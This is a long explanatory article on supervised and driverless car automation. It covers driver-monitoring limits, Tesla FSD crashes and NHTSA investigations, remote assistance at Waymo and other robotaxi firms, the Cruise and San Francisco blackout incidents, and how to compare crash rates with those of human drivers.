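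A wheel sensor does not detect where a driver is looking. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, and some drivers have defeated torque sensors by attaching objects to the wheel. The sensor can also trigger warnings for drivers who are holding the wheel. In a month-long trial published in 2024 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, 14 people drove about 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and set off 3,858 attention warnings. About half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to register. The drivers learned to nudge the wheel quickly, which stopped the warnings whether or not they had looked up.

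Cameras are better at catching a driver who looks down or falls asleep. But sunglasses, poor light or an unusual sitting position can stop them from working, and no camera can tell whether a driver who faces the road is thinking about it. How well the monitoring works also depends on what the car does with the readings. In March 2024 IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial-automation systems, including how they monitor attention and how they respond to a driver who ignores the alerts. It rated 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable.

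Monitoring also acts only after attention has slipped. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA asked how the company's system keeps drivers engaged when the monitoring is not sounding an alert. A car could do this by showing what it has detected and what it is about to do, early enough for the driver to notice an undetected pedestrian or a wrong turn before the car reaches it.

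### The Fairfield crash

Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into four lanes of Interstate 80 near Fairfield, California, that highway patrol officers had closed with flares and cones after a fatal crash. It was traveling at freeway speed and hit a parked patrol car with two officers inside, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*. Both were seriously injured, and a Fairfield hospital released them the next day. Two other officers standing behind the patrol car ran clear, according to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*. Dashcam video shows the Tesla driving through the flares and hitting the patrol car.

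The rest depends on the account of the driver, a 22-year-old man who told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's most capable Level 2 system, switched on. Investigators said he was not drunk. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* noted that investigators had not independently confirmed that FSD was active at the moment of impact, though the car's data logs could show whether it was. Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on* reported that the highway patrol had also not released the model or the software version, or said whether the system had been on throughout.

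If the account is accurate, FSD did not respond adequately to cones, flares and flashing lights, and the driver monitoring either did not detect that the man was asleep or did not stop the car in time. If FSD was off, or had switched itself off earlier, the crash is much weaker evidence about supervised driving.

In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 ran into a house in Texas and killed a woman inside. Local authorities first reported that the assistance system was engaged. The NTSB then found that the driver had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. The change in the account is a good reason to wait for the logs before drawing conclusions about a crash. The driver said that he had passed out after switching FSD on, and investigators have not established why he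 accelerated. Whatever the reason, the crash complicates the idea that the human is the safeguard, because a car that always lets its driver override it will also do so when the driver makes a mistake or loses consciousness.

### Seeing the error

A driver can look at a hazard and still not act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a car on a test track for about half an hour. The automation was highly reliable, but the researchers had told participants that it was not perfect and that they had to supervise it. Then the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary object, either a large bag or a dummy car, which the automation did not avoid. Twenty-one participants (28%) hit the object even though they were looking at it. Reminders to watch the road kept people's eyes on the road but did not prevent these crashes.

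The drivers who crashed apparently expected the car to deal with the object. Being on a test track may have encouraged that trust, since people don't expect researchers to arrange a real accident. The result still shows the main gap in camera monitoring, because a camera system would have rated these drivers as attentive even though they crashed.

In fog or low sun, the driver also has to judge what the car can detect. FSD relies on cameras alone, and a driver who can make out the lorry ahead may assume that the software can detect it too. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of this weakness (PE24031) in October 2024, after four crashes, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis (EA26002) on 18 March 2026. By then it had identified nine crashes in glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*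 (2026).

FSD includes software that is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead, or never detected it. Tesla began developing an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

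How the warning looks and sounds also matters. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA has asked what evidence supported the change. A driver who is watching the road, as a supervisor should, can easily miss a silent message. There can be reasons for a gentler warning, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds in every patch of sunlight. Software that reacts too readily may also brake for no reason. The regulator has therefore asked Tesla what it gave up when it reduced false detections and needless braking.

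An engineering analysis means that NHTSA has found evidence that a problem may be real and significant, according to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. It is not a finding that the cars are defective. EA26002 covers about 3.2 million vehicles. The nine crashes may be an undercount, since gaps in Tesla's data prevented a uniform search for similar cases. In July 2026 NHTSA demanded further information by 12 August, including studies of how quickly FSD drivers react. This appears to be the latest public step.

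### Having the time

Researchers have studied reaction times mainly by asking people to take over from an automated car. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 such studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. People took longer when holding a phone or tablet, and reacted faster when the situation was urgent or they had practised.

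*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long drivers take to resume control without time pressure, because in an emergency people may grab the wheel before they understand the scene. The 26 participants drove in a simulator at 70 mph and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over after a request. At that speed, a car travels about 60 m in 1.9 seconds and 800 m in 25.7 seconds.

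These figures apply only loosely to Level 2. A Level 2 driver should already be watching the road, and so should take over faster than someone who has to put down a tablet first. But nearly all the experiments began with a clear request to take over. Level 2 drivers often get no signal except the error itself, and they spend part of their time deciding whether it is an error.

According to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the agency opened its other FSD investigation, PE25012, in October 2025 to examine cars that ran red lights or moved into lanes of oncoming traffic. It wanted to know whether unexpected manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision", meaning that they happen too fast for the driver to prevent them.

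The opening file covered about 2.9 million vehicles and listed 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. In six of the crashes, a Tesla with FSD engaged ran a red light at a junction and collided with other vehicles. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable fault, and Tesla has since taken action there. Other drivers complained that FSD crossed double yellow lines or turned into a road the wrong way despite the signs.

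At least some of the cars at red lights had first come to a complete stop. That is a bad moment for an error, because the driver has just seen the car behave correctly. Suppose the car then pulls away at 2 m/s² and the crossing traffic is 8 m ahead. If the driver brakes after 2 seconds, the car has travelled 4 m, needs about another 1.1 m to stop when braking at 7 m/s², and stops almost 3 m short of the crossing lane. If the driver takes 2.7 seconds, the average from the takeover experiments, the car travels 7.3 m before braking and another 2.1 m while stopping, which puts it about 1.4 m inside the lane. The driver might take the extra 0.7 seconds to wonder whether the light has changed, and that delay could lead to a crash.

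The number of reported incidents in PE25012 had risen to 80 by early December 2025, according to EVMagz: 62 complaints from drivers, 14 reports from Tesla and four media accounts. Complaints are allegations, and the total depends partly on how many people know they can complain. NHTSA sent Tesla a detailed request that month, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). A year later, the case still appears to be at the preliminary stage, with no upgrade, closure or recall.

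### Knowing what to do

Drivers first have to know that intervening is their job. In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (2022), Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli surveyed about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems. Among users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 53% said they were comfortable treating their vehicle as self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users. All three systems require the same supervision, so their automation level alone cannot explain the difference. The systems themselves, their advertising and the people who buy them could all contribute.

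NHTSA suspects a similar misunderstanding behind the nine low-visibility crashes. It wrote that the drivers may not have known that conditions had disabled FSD's ability to respond to hazards, or that they were responsible for avoiding those hazards. It cited 15 public messages from Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked whether each implied more automation than the system has. One was a Tesla post saying that FSD could drive in "whiteout conditions". In another, a user asked whether texting at the wheel was now allowed, and Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Tesla states on its website that FSD requires active supervision, but in smaller print at the bottom of a page headed "Drives for You".

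A driver who understands the job still needs the skill to do it. Someone taking over in a bend must find the right steering angle immediately, with no feel for the forces the software has been balancing. Steering too sharply can turn a small error into a worse one. Bainbridge recommended that plant operators practise regularly, by hand or in a simulator. Few car owners get either kind of practice unless they sometimes choose to switch the system off.

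### Whether assistance still prevents crashes

None of this proves that supervised systems make driving more dangerous. Drivers without assistance also text, drift out of their lanes and fall asleep. Software that holds the lane while a tired driver nods off may prevent many crashes for each one it fails to prevent, but police reports do not record the crashes it prevents. A fair test compares drivers using the system with the same drivers unassisted, not with a perfect driver, and allows for the possibility that some drivers nod off because the system leaves them less to do.

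Simple safety features have passed this sort of test. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (Cicchino, 2017) found that cars with both features had about 50% fewer police-reported front-to-rear crashes than the same models without them. But emergency braking acts only for a moment and leaves the person driving, so it gives them little reason to stop paying attention. Partial automation has no comparable record. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, studied Nissan and BMW cars and found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those the cars' other safety features already prevented. The systems studied were older and simpler than FSD, so the result does not settle whether FSD reduces crashes.

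Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported three more deadly crashes in which federal filings listed one of these systems as engaged. Heavy redaction limits what outsiders can learn from the filings, and nobody can say whether three crashes are many or few without knowing how many miles were driven. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, which would supply that figure.

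Even a crash rate per mile can mislead if drivers use a system mostly on safer roads. In a hypothetical case, motorways have one crash per million miles, city streets have four, and the system has no effect on safety. If assisted driving is 80% motorway and 20% city, its crash rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 per million miles. If manual driving is 20% motorway and 80% city, its crash rate is 3.4 per million miles. The system therefore appears to cut the crash rate by about half. Differences of this kind would have to be ruled out before Tesla's published safety figures could show a benefit.

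Handovers also make it harder to attribute crashes. If a driver grabs the wheel one second before hitting a lorry, a count based on who was driving at impact records the crash as manual driving. For the low-visibility cases, NHTSA therefore includes any crash in which FSD was engaged within the preceding 15 seconds. This rule captures system errors that were followed by a late takeover, but it can also include crashes that the driver caused.

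A trial could avoid most of these difficulties by comparing drivers instead of miles. FSD costs $99 a month in the United States, so Tesla could offer free months to a random half of eligible owners and count every crash in both groups, whether or not the system was on. Random assignment would make the groups similar in their roads, cars and driving habits, and the difference in crashes would reflect both those that the system prevents and those that inattention adds. The trial would need a very large number of cars, because many owners would decline the offer and serious crashes are rare, but Tesla has millions on the road.

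## Driverless operation, safe stopping and remote human help

When the driving seat is empty, the car's software must do everything a supervising driver would, including the fallback when normal driving cannot continue. If a sensor fails or the road becomes impassable, the software must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop, usually at the side of the road. This requires working brakes, steering and computers, so developers fit duplicates of the most important parts. People still help remotely when the software cannot determine with confidence what to do, and field crews drive out to cars that cannot continue.

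### Advice, driving and monitoring

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice while the car controls its own motion. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes in real time. In remote monitoring, the person only watches the car or its data.

If the connection drops, a car that receives remote advice keeps driving, because its software was driving all along. A remotely driven car loses its driver and must stop by itself. A monitored car keeps driving with nobody watching it.

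Delay also matters far more to a remote driver. If pictures and commands each take 250 milliseconds to arrive, they add half a second to the driver's own reaction time. In that half-second, the car travels 2.2 m at 10 mph (16 km/h) and about 7 m at 50 km/h. The same delay makes little difference to a car waiting at a junction for advice.

Some remote help tools come close to remote driving. Waymo has one for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained employee can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, with its wheels at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. The employee chooses the movement, much as a remote driver would. Waymo reported in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training.

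Waymo's remote staff respond to requests from cars rather than watching them continuously. This spares them long, uneventful monitoring, which people do badly. But they can help only with problems the software recognises, so a car will not request help when its software is confident but wrong.

### One request for help

Aurora (2026), a developer of driverless lorries, and six other companies described their remote staff in letters to Edward Markey, a US senator. Waymo's letter gives enough detail to follow a single request for help, such as one from a car stuck behind a parked lorry.

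1. The car sends a question and continues to make its own driving decisions. It may ask even when it could confidently proceed.
2. Waymo's system assigns the question to a free agent with a certificate for that type of request. Agents handle anything from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle.
3. The data typically takes about 150 milliseconds to reach a centre in the United States and 250 milliseconds to reach one abroad.
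4. The agent looks at the scene and replies. The whole exchange takes seconds on average, and the car usually resolves its question before the answer arrives.
5. The car checks the advice against what its sensors now detect, then follows, delays or rejects it. In a video that Waymo published, a car holds back from a suggested path because a cyclist is about to ride through it.
6. The agent returns to a general pool and may next help a different car.

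The check in step 5 works well for a suggested path, because the sensors can detect a cyclist on it. It is weaker when the car asks for a fact it could not establish itself. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the letters, cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote agent. A check for obstacles would not catch this kind of mistake, because passing a bus can be illegal even when the path is clear.

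### What the companies have disclosed

Markey sent his questions on 3 February 2026. The next day he questioned Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, at a Senate hearing. Peña revealed there that some of the company's agents work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Blaze reported that Peña agreed that people help the cars through difficult situations but said they "do not remotely drive the vehicles". He could not say how many agents worked abroad.

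Waymo supplied the figures two weeks later. About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Roughly half of its agents were in the Philippines. The team that deals with collisions and the police works entirely in the United States.

| Company | Location of remote staff | One-way delay, in milliseconds | Can staff drive the vehicle? |
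|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 (US), 250 (abroad) | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool |
| Tesla | Austin, Palo Alto | Not disclosed | Yes, as a last resort, up to 10 mph |
| Zoox | United States | Up to 333 | No |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 | No |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 from the car, 80 to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
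| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |

According to Tesla's letter, a remote operator may take control only when the car is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph, and only after other remedies have failed. The purpose is to move a badly placed car without waiting for a field crew or the emergency services. Tesla's staff can also change a car's path, restart its systems or make it move a short distance forwards or backwards.

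Markey's office objects to Waymo's overseas staff partly because of the longer delay. Waymo replies that the route through the network matters more than distance, and that its two US centres have the same delay despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. The extra 100 milliseconds matters little in an exchange that takes seconds. A more serious objection is that the overseas agents need only a Philippine driving licence. The answer to a question about a school bus, for instance, depends on the law where the car is. Waymo says it trains these agents on local road rules and retrains all agents every six months.

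All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help. Waymo's rate can't be worked out from its staffing figures either, because 70 agents would be enough whether its cars needed help often or seldom. Its cars drove about 4 million miles a week, or 23,800 miles an hour. If each answer takes 30 seconds of an agent's time, 70 agents can give up to 8,400 answers an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles driven.

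Motional disclosed only what prompted its vehicles' requests for remote help. Unusual stationary obstacles prompted about 90% of them in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. This drop suggests that the software now handles such obstacles better, but it does not show how many requests the vehicles still make.

### When pulling over is the wrong response

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked but ran over her before stopping. Then it pulled towards the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h. She survived with severe injuries.

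Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed the crash in a report published in January 2024. The software had wrongly registered a collision with the side of the car. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact because it clears the lane and reduces the risk of a second crash, but in this case the car needed to stay where it was. A camera on its left side showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not recognise or track her after the impact.

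A human driver might also have misjudged where the woman had landed, but would probably have known they had hit someone and looked before moving. Cruise's software had lost track of her and carried out a routine meant for a different kind of crash. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In November 2023 the company recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to a collision, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

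Waiting for a person's approval before moving can also be dangerous, because the car may be standing in fast traffic and the answer may not come. According to Waymo's letter, its cars alert staff to a possible collision within about a tenth of a second but will pull over with or without confirmation. The software therefore has to determine, before the car moves, whether anyone could be under or beside it.

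### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out many of San Francisco's traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But at some signals the cars sent requests for a remote agent to confirm that they could go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars.

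Waymo (2026) reported in a January filing to California's passenger-transport regulator that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. Requests began to overwhelm the agents at about 5 pm, and some cars waited at junctions for a reply. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some because of ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself.

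The other stops, up to 64, ended only when someone retrieved the car. Even a brief stop can do harm if it delays an ambulance. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that encountered a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city counted 42 reported incidents with driverless cars, compared with six the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 pm and 8 pm, when Waymo had stopped offering rides but its cars were still on the streets.

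Staffing that is ample on an ordinary day can fail in these conditions. Take a fleet of 3,000 cars with 70 agents, or about 43 cars per agent. Suppose each car asks for help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. The average number of busy agents is then

3,000 × 30 / 3,600 = 25.

If the cars need help independently of one another, the number of agents needed at any moment has a standard deviation of about √25 = 5. Needing 70 agents at once would be nine standard deviations above the average of 25, so it would practically never happen by chance.

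Now suppose that the traffic lights fail and 800 cars request help at the same moment. The agents answer 70 cars every 30 seconds, so after two minutes they have answered 280 and 520 are still waiting. The last car gets its answer after six minutes. By then, the first cars have reached another dark signal and requested help again. Doubling the number of agents would still leave 240 cars waiting after two minutes.

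Driverless cars tend to need help at the same time because they share software and surroundings. A traffic light that has lost power triggers the same request for help from every car that reaches it. Human drivers may also hesitate there, but each decides alone rather than waiting in a queue for remote help.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff may have to free the cars in a particular order. Smith speculated that poor handling of the queue, as well as any shortage of staff, had lengthened the delays.

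Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars got into difficulty. Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and can take robotaxis out of service or bring in more people.

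Reducing the number of requests cars send to remote staff helps more than adding staff, but a car that sends fewer requests will sometimes proceed when it should have checked, perhaps at a junction where a police officer is directing traffic. The Cruise car acted on an incorrect assessment without contacting anyone, while the Waymo cars sent requests about signals that they could usually cross unaided. Developers have to balance these two failures when they set the threshold for requesting help.

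An earthquake could knock out the mobile network as well as the traffic lights, and every driverless car would then have to find a safe place to stop without remote advice. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size and joint exercises to test them. After a city hearing in March 2026, the county transportation authority (SFCTA) wrote in a summary that Waymo had apologised, and that Waymo and the city agreed that companies rely too much on emergency crews to move disabled cars.

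### Tesla's move to empty cars

Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car. These monitors could tell the car to stop but had no steering wheel in front of them. Tesla began testing without monitors in December 2025 and offered the first public rides without them in January 2026. Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers* noted that observers had seen a chase car following the driverless cars, so some of the supervision may only have moved to another vehicle.

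At first, Tesla mixed a few cars without safety monitors into a fleet that otherwise kept them (Klender, 2026, *Tesla launches public Robotaxi rides in Austin with no Safety Monitor*). By August 2026 the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). The distance driven without a monitor rose from 380,000 miles in late July to more than a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). By 18 October it had reached about 3.1 million miles, two-thirds of them in Austin, according to Tesla figures published by TecnoAndroid (2026, *Robotaxi Tesla*).

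Tesla opened public Cybercab rides in Austin in September. It extended them to Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Tesla uses the Model Y in the other Texas and Florida cities where it offers driverless rides. In mid-November, Tesla had 1,507 vehicles registered for driverless operation in Texas and Waymo had 1,321, but Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) notes that a registered car is not necessarily carrying passengers.

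In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla's cars still have a person in the driving seat. UA.News' *Tesla begins deploying Cybercab robotaxis in Dallas* attributes this to California's requirements. Passengers there book under the same Robotaxi brand but travel in a supervised, Level 2 car.

Removing the monitors makes Tesla's remote staff more important. A police officer can drive a stranded Model Y away, but a Cybercab has no steering wheel. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted five interventions by remote operators in federal crash reports. This count does not show how often they step in on ordinary trips.

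### Delivery robots, robot dogs and humanoids

Remote driving suits a delivery robot better than a car, because a machine moving at walking pace can tolerate longer delays. Staff in Colombia plotted paths for Kiwibot's robots, which delivered food around the university in Berkeley, California. The San Francisco Chronicle reported in 2019 that these operators sent new instructions every five to ten seconds. Coco, one of the two companies with robots on Chicago's pavements, began with remote pilots and has since moved towards autonomy. A robot that loses its connection can stop, although it may then block the pavement.

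A robot dog on a staircase cannot always stop where it is. According to Sabouri (2026), in the survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, it has to adjust its balance 100 to 1,000 times a second, and a delay of 50 milliseconds can make it miss a step and fall. Sabouri also considers delays of 50 to 200 milliseconds acceptable for ordinary handheld control. These figures can be compatible if the robot's own software keeps it balanced while the operator chooses only direction and speed. An operator who controlled each footstep would need a much faster connection. Much of the survey's evidence comes from drones, cars and other robots, so its figures for robot dogs are approximate.

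Humanoid robots have hands, so they can be given tasks that current software often cannot do unaided. In October 2025, the robotics company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a household humanoid. If Neo does not know how to do a chore, the owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee controls the robot through a virtual-reality headset. A Wall Street Journal reporter who tried Neo that month saw a person operate it for every task. The operator can see inside the owner's home during these sessions, which makes privacy a problem that is mostly absent with robotaxis.

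These sessions also produce examples that the robot's software can learn from. Motional similarly uses the paths its remote staff approve as training data, which should reduce the need for help. A company can therefore use many remote operators early on and still expect to need fewer later. But a humanoid folding laundry under remote control is evidence of its hardware's ability and its operator's skill, not of its ability to fold laundry by itself.

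### Is a machine that calls for help "fully" self-driving?

Under SAE International's definitions, a Level 4 car stays at Level 4 when remote staff only advise it. Aurora compares its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers, since a driver who phones a dispatcher for directions is still the driver. If no remote staff answer, Aurora requires the lorry to keep itself safe, for example by pulling off the motorway.

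The argument against the label is that a service that cannot run without people is not fully automatic, whoever controls the brakes. Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. Smith objects on more technical grounds that a car has arguably failed to perform its own fallback if it pauses in a live lane to wait for advice when a human driver would not. Such a car would be closer to Level 3, with the remote person as part of the fallback.

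Both answers are reasonable because the first describes the driving and the second describes the service. A car that asks for advice still meets the definition of driving itself if it drives on safely or parks out of the way when no answer comes. The Waymo cars that waited at dark junctions did not meet it, at least while they waited. A Tesla operator who moves a safely parked car is doing a tow-truck driver's job, but one who moves a car out of a junction is completing a fallback that the software did not finish.

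Smith has pressed SAE International for four years to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. A suitable standard could prevent a developer from counting a stop in the middle of a junction as a successful fallback. To show how much a service depends on people, companies would have to publish how many requests for help their cars make per mile and how many of those the cars could not resolve without an answer.

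## What crash rates and recurring failures show

People may call a self-driving car safe because it seldom injures anyone, or because it behaves correctly in rare situations, such as when a school bus stops ahead and children may run across the road. A car could drive past a hundred stopped school buses without hitting a child, so its injury rate would stay low even though parents would find its behaviour unacceptable.

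Crash rates are evidence about injuries, and they reflect almost none of the mistakes that happen to hurt nobody. Those mistakes become known mainly through recalls, traffic citations and videos.

### Comparing a robotaxi with human drivers

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the distance driven, usually in millions of miles. The number of crashes alone can mislead: accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, while the rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

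Self-driving cars' crash rates have to be compared with those of human drivers on similar roads. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the areas where it operates have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Its own cars had 0.56 and 0.67. The human rate varies far more between the two cities than Waymo's does, so a national average would be a poor comparison for either.

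The crashes being compared also have to be equally severe. Robotaxi companies must report many minor scrapes that a human driver would never report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the institute's researchers reviewed 736 crashes in which automation was engaged and judged only 22% serious enough for a reasonable person to have called the police.

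Even among crashes that injure someone, about 32% are never reported to the police, according to a federal estimate. Dividing the police count by 0.68, the share that is reported, corrects for this and raises the estimated injury crash rate for human drivers by nearly half.

Finally, crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers have to count the same thing. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so the second figure is the right benchmark. A fleet that drove exactly as well as people would look about 75% worse if it were compared with the first.

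### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers, using the crash reports it must send to NHTSA. It includes every crash that meets its criteria, whoever was at fault. The human benchmark comes from police records of passenger-vehicle crashes on ordinary streets in the same counties, weighted toward the districts where Waymo drives most.

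On this basis, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers. The table converts Waymo's published rates and differences into approximate numbers of crashes. Its last column shows how much chance alone could have changed each result, assuming that crashes are independent events and the human benchmark is exact.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
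|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. An error in the benchmark is a more plausible explanation, and the intervals don't account for one. The largest adjustment is the correction for unreported injuries. Without it, the human rate would fall to about 2.6 and the reduction to about 74%. Waymo doesn't apply this correction to airbag crashes, where the reduction is still 82%.

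About half of the injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, where Waymo's advantage over human drivers was smallest, with 48% fewer injury crashes. At junctions, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles than human drivers did.

Waymo's methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals and the data are public, but the company analysed its own record. The independent IIHS study is therefore better evidence. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and finds 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had. There were 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The 68% figure also depends partly on how the researchers judged, from brief reports, which crashes a person would have reported.

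Waymo's cars are newer than most, and newer cars crash less, but this explains little of the gap in injury claims between Waymo and human drivers. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, found that over 25 million miles Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

The analysis's omissions are harder to dismiss. If a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits someone else, the analysis counts the crash only if the Waymo was also hit. The benchmark is not adjusted for time of day and comes from cities with hardly any snow. It also excludes freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them for a comparison.

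### The rule of three

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so they take far more driving to measure. American roads see about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has the same death rate, r. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is

P(no deaths) = e^(−rn).

This falls to 5% when rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. A fleet with no deaths must therefore drive

n = 3 / r = 3 / (1.1 per 100 million miles) ≈ 273 million miles

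before anyone can say with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human one. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the rate is at least 20% lower would take about 341 million miles without a death.

Waymo's total is almost exactly 273 million miles, but its cars have been in fatal crashes, including at least two in 2025. In January, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck him. Waymo's cars did not start either collision, but a fair comparison must include these crashes because the human statistics also include drivers who did nothing wrong.

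Each death raises the distance required. With two deaths, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3 and the distance rises to about 570 million miles. These distances are rough because the national rate includes rural roads and freeways and counts people killed rather than vehicles involved.

Waymo says it has driven too few miles to test for a difference in deaths, and it includes deaths in its serious-injury category. The large reduction in that category is encouraging, but it is based on three crashes.

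The rule is also hard to meet, even for a fleet that is safer than human drivers. A fleet with half the human death rate would still average 1.5 deaths in 273 million miles, and would have only a 22% chance of having none. A death over that distance would therefore not show that the fleet was dangerous, just as a shorter record without a death would not show that it was safe.

### Tesla's figures

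In 2025, Tesla executives said that a car using FSD, the company's supervised driving system, was ten times safer than a human driver. Carrier Management (2026), in its version of a Reuters investigation from May, attributes much of that figure to Tesla comparing crashes of different severity. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with federal figures for all crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Many crashes disable a car without setting off an airbag.

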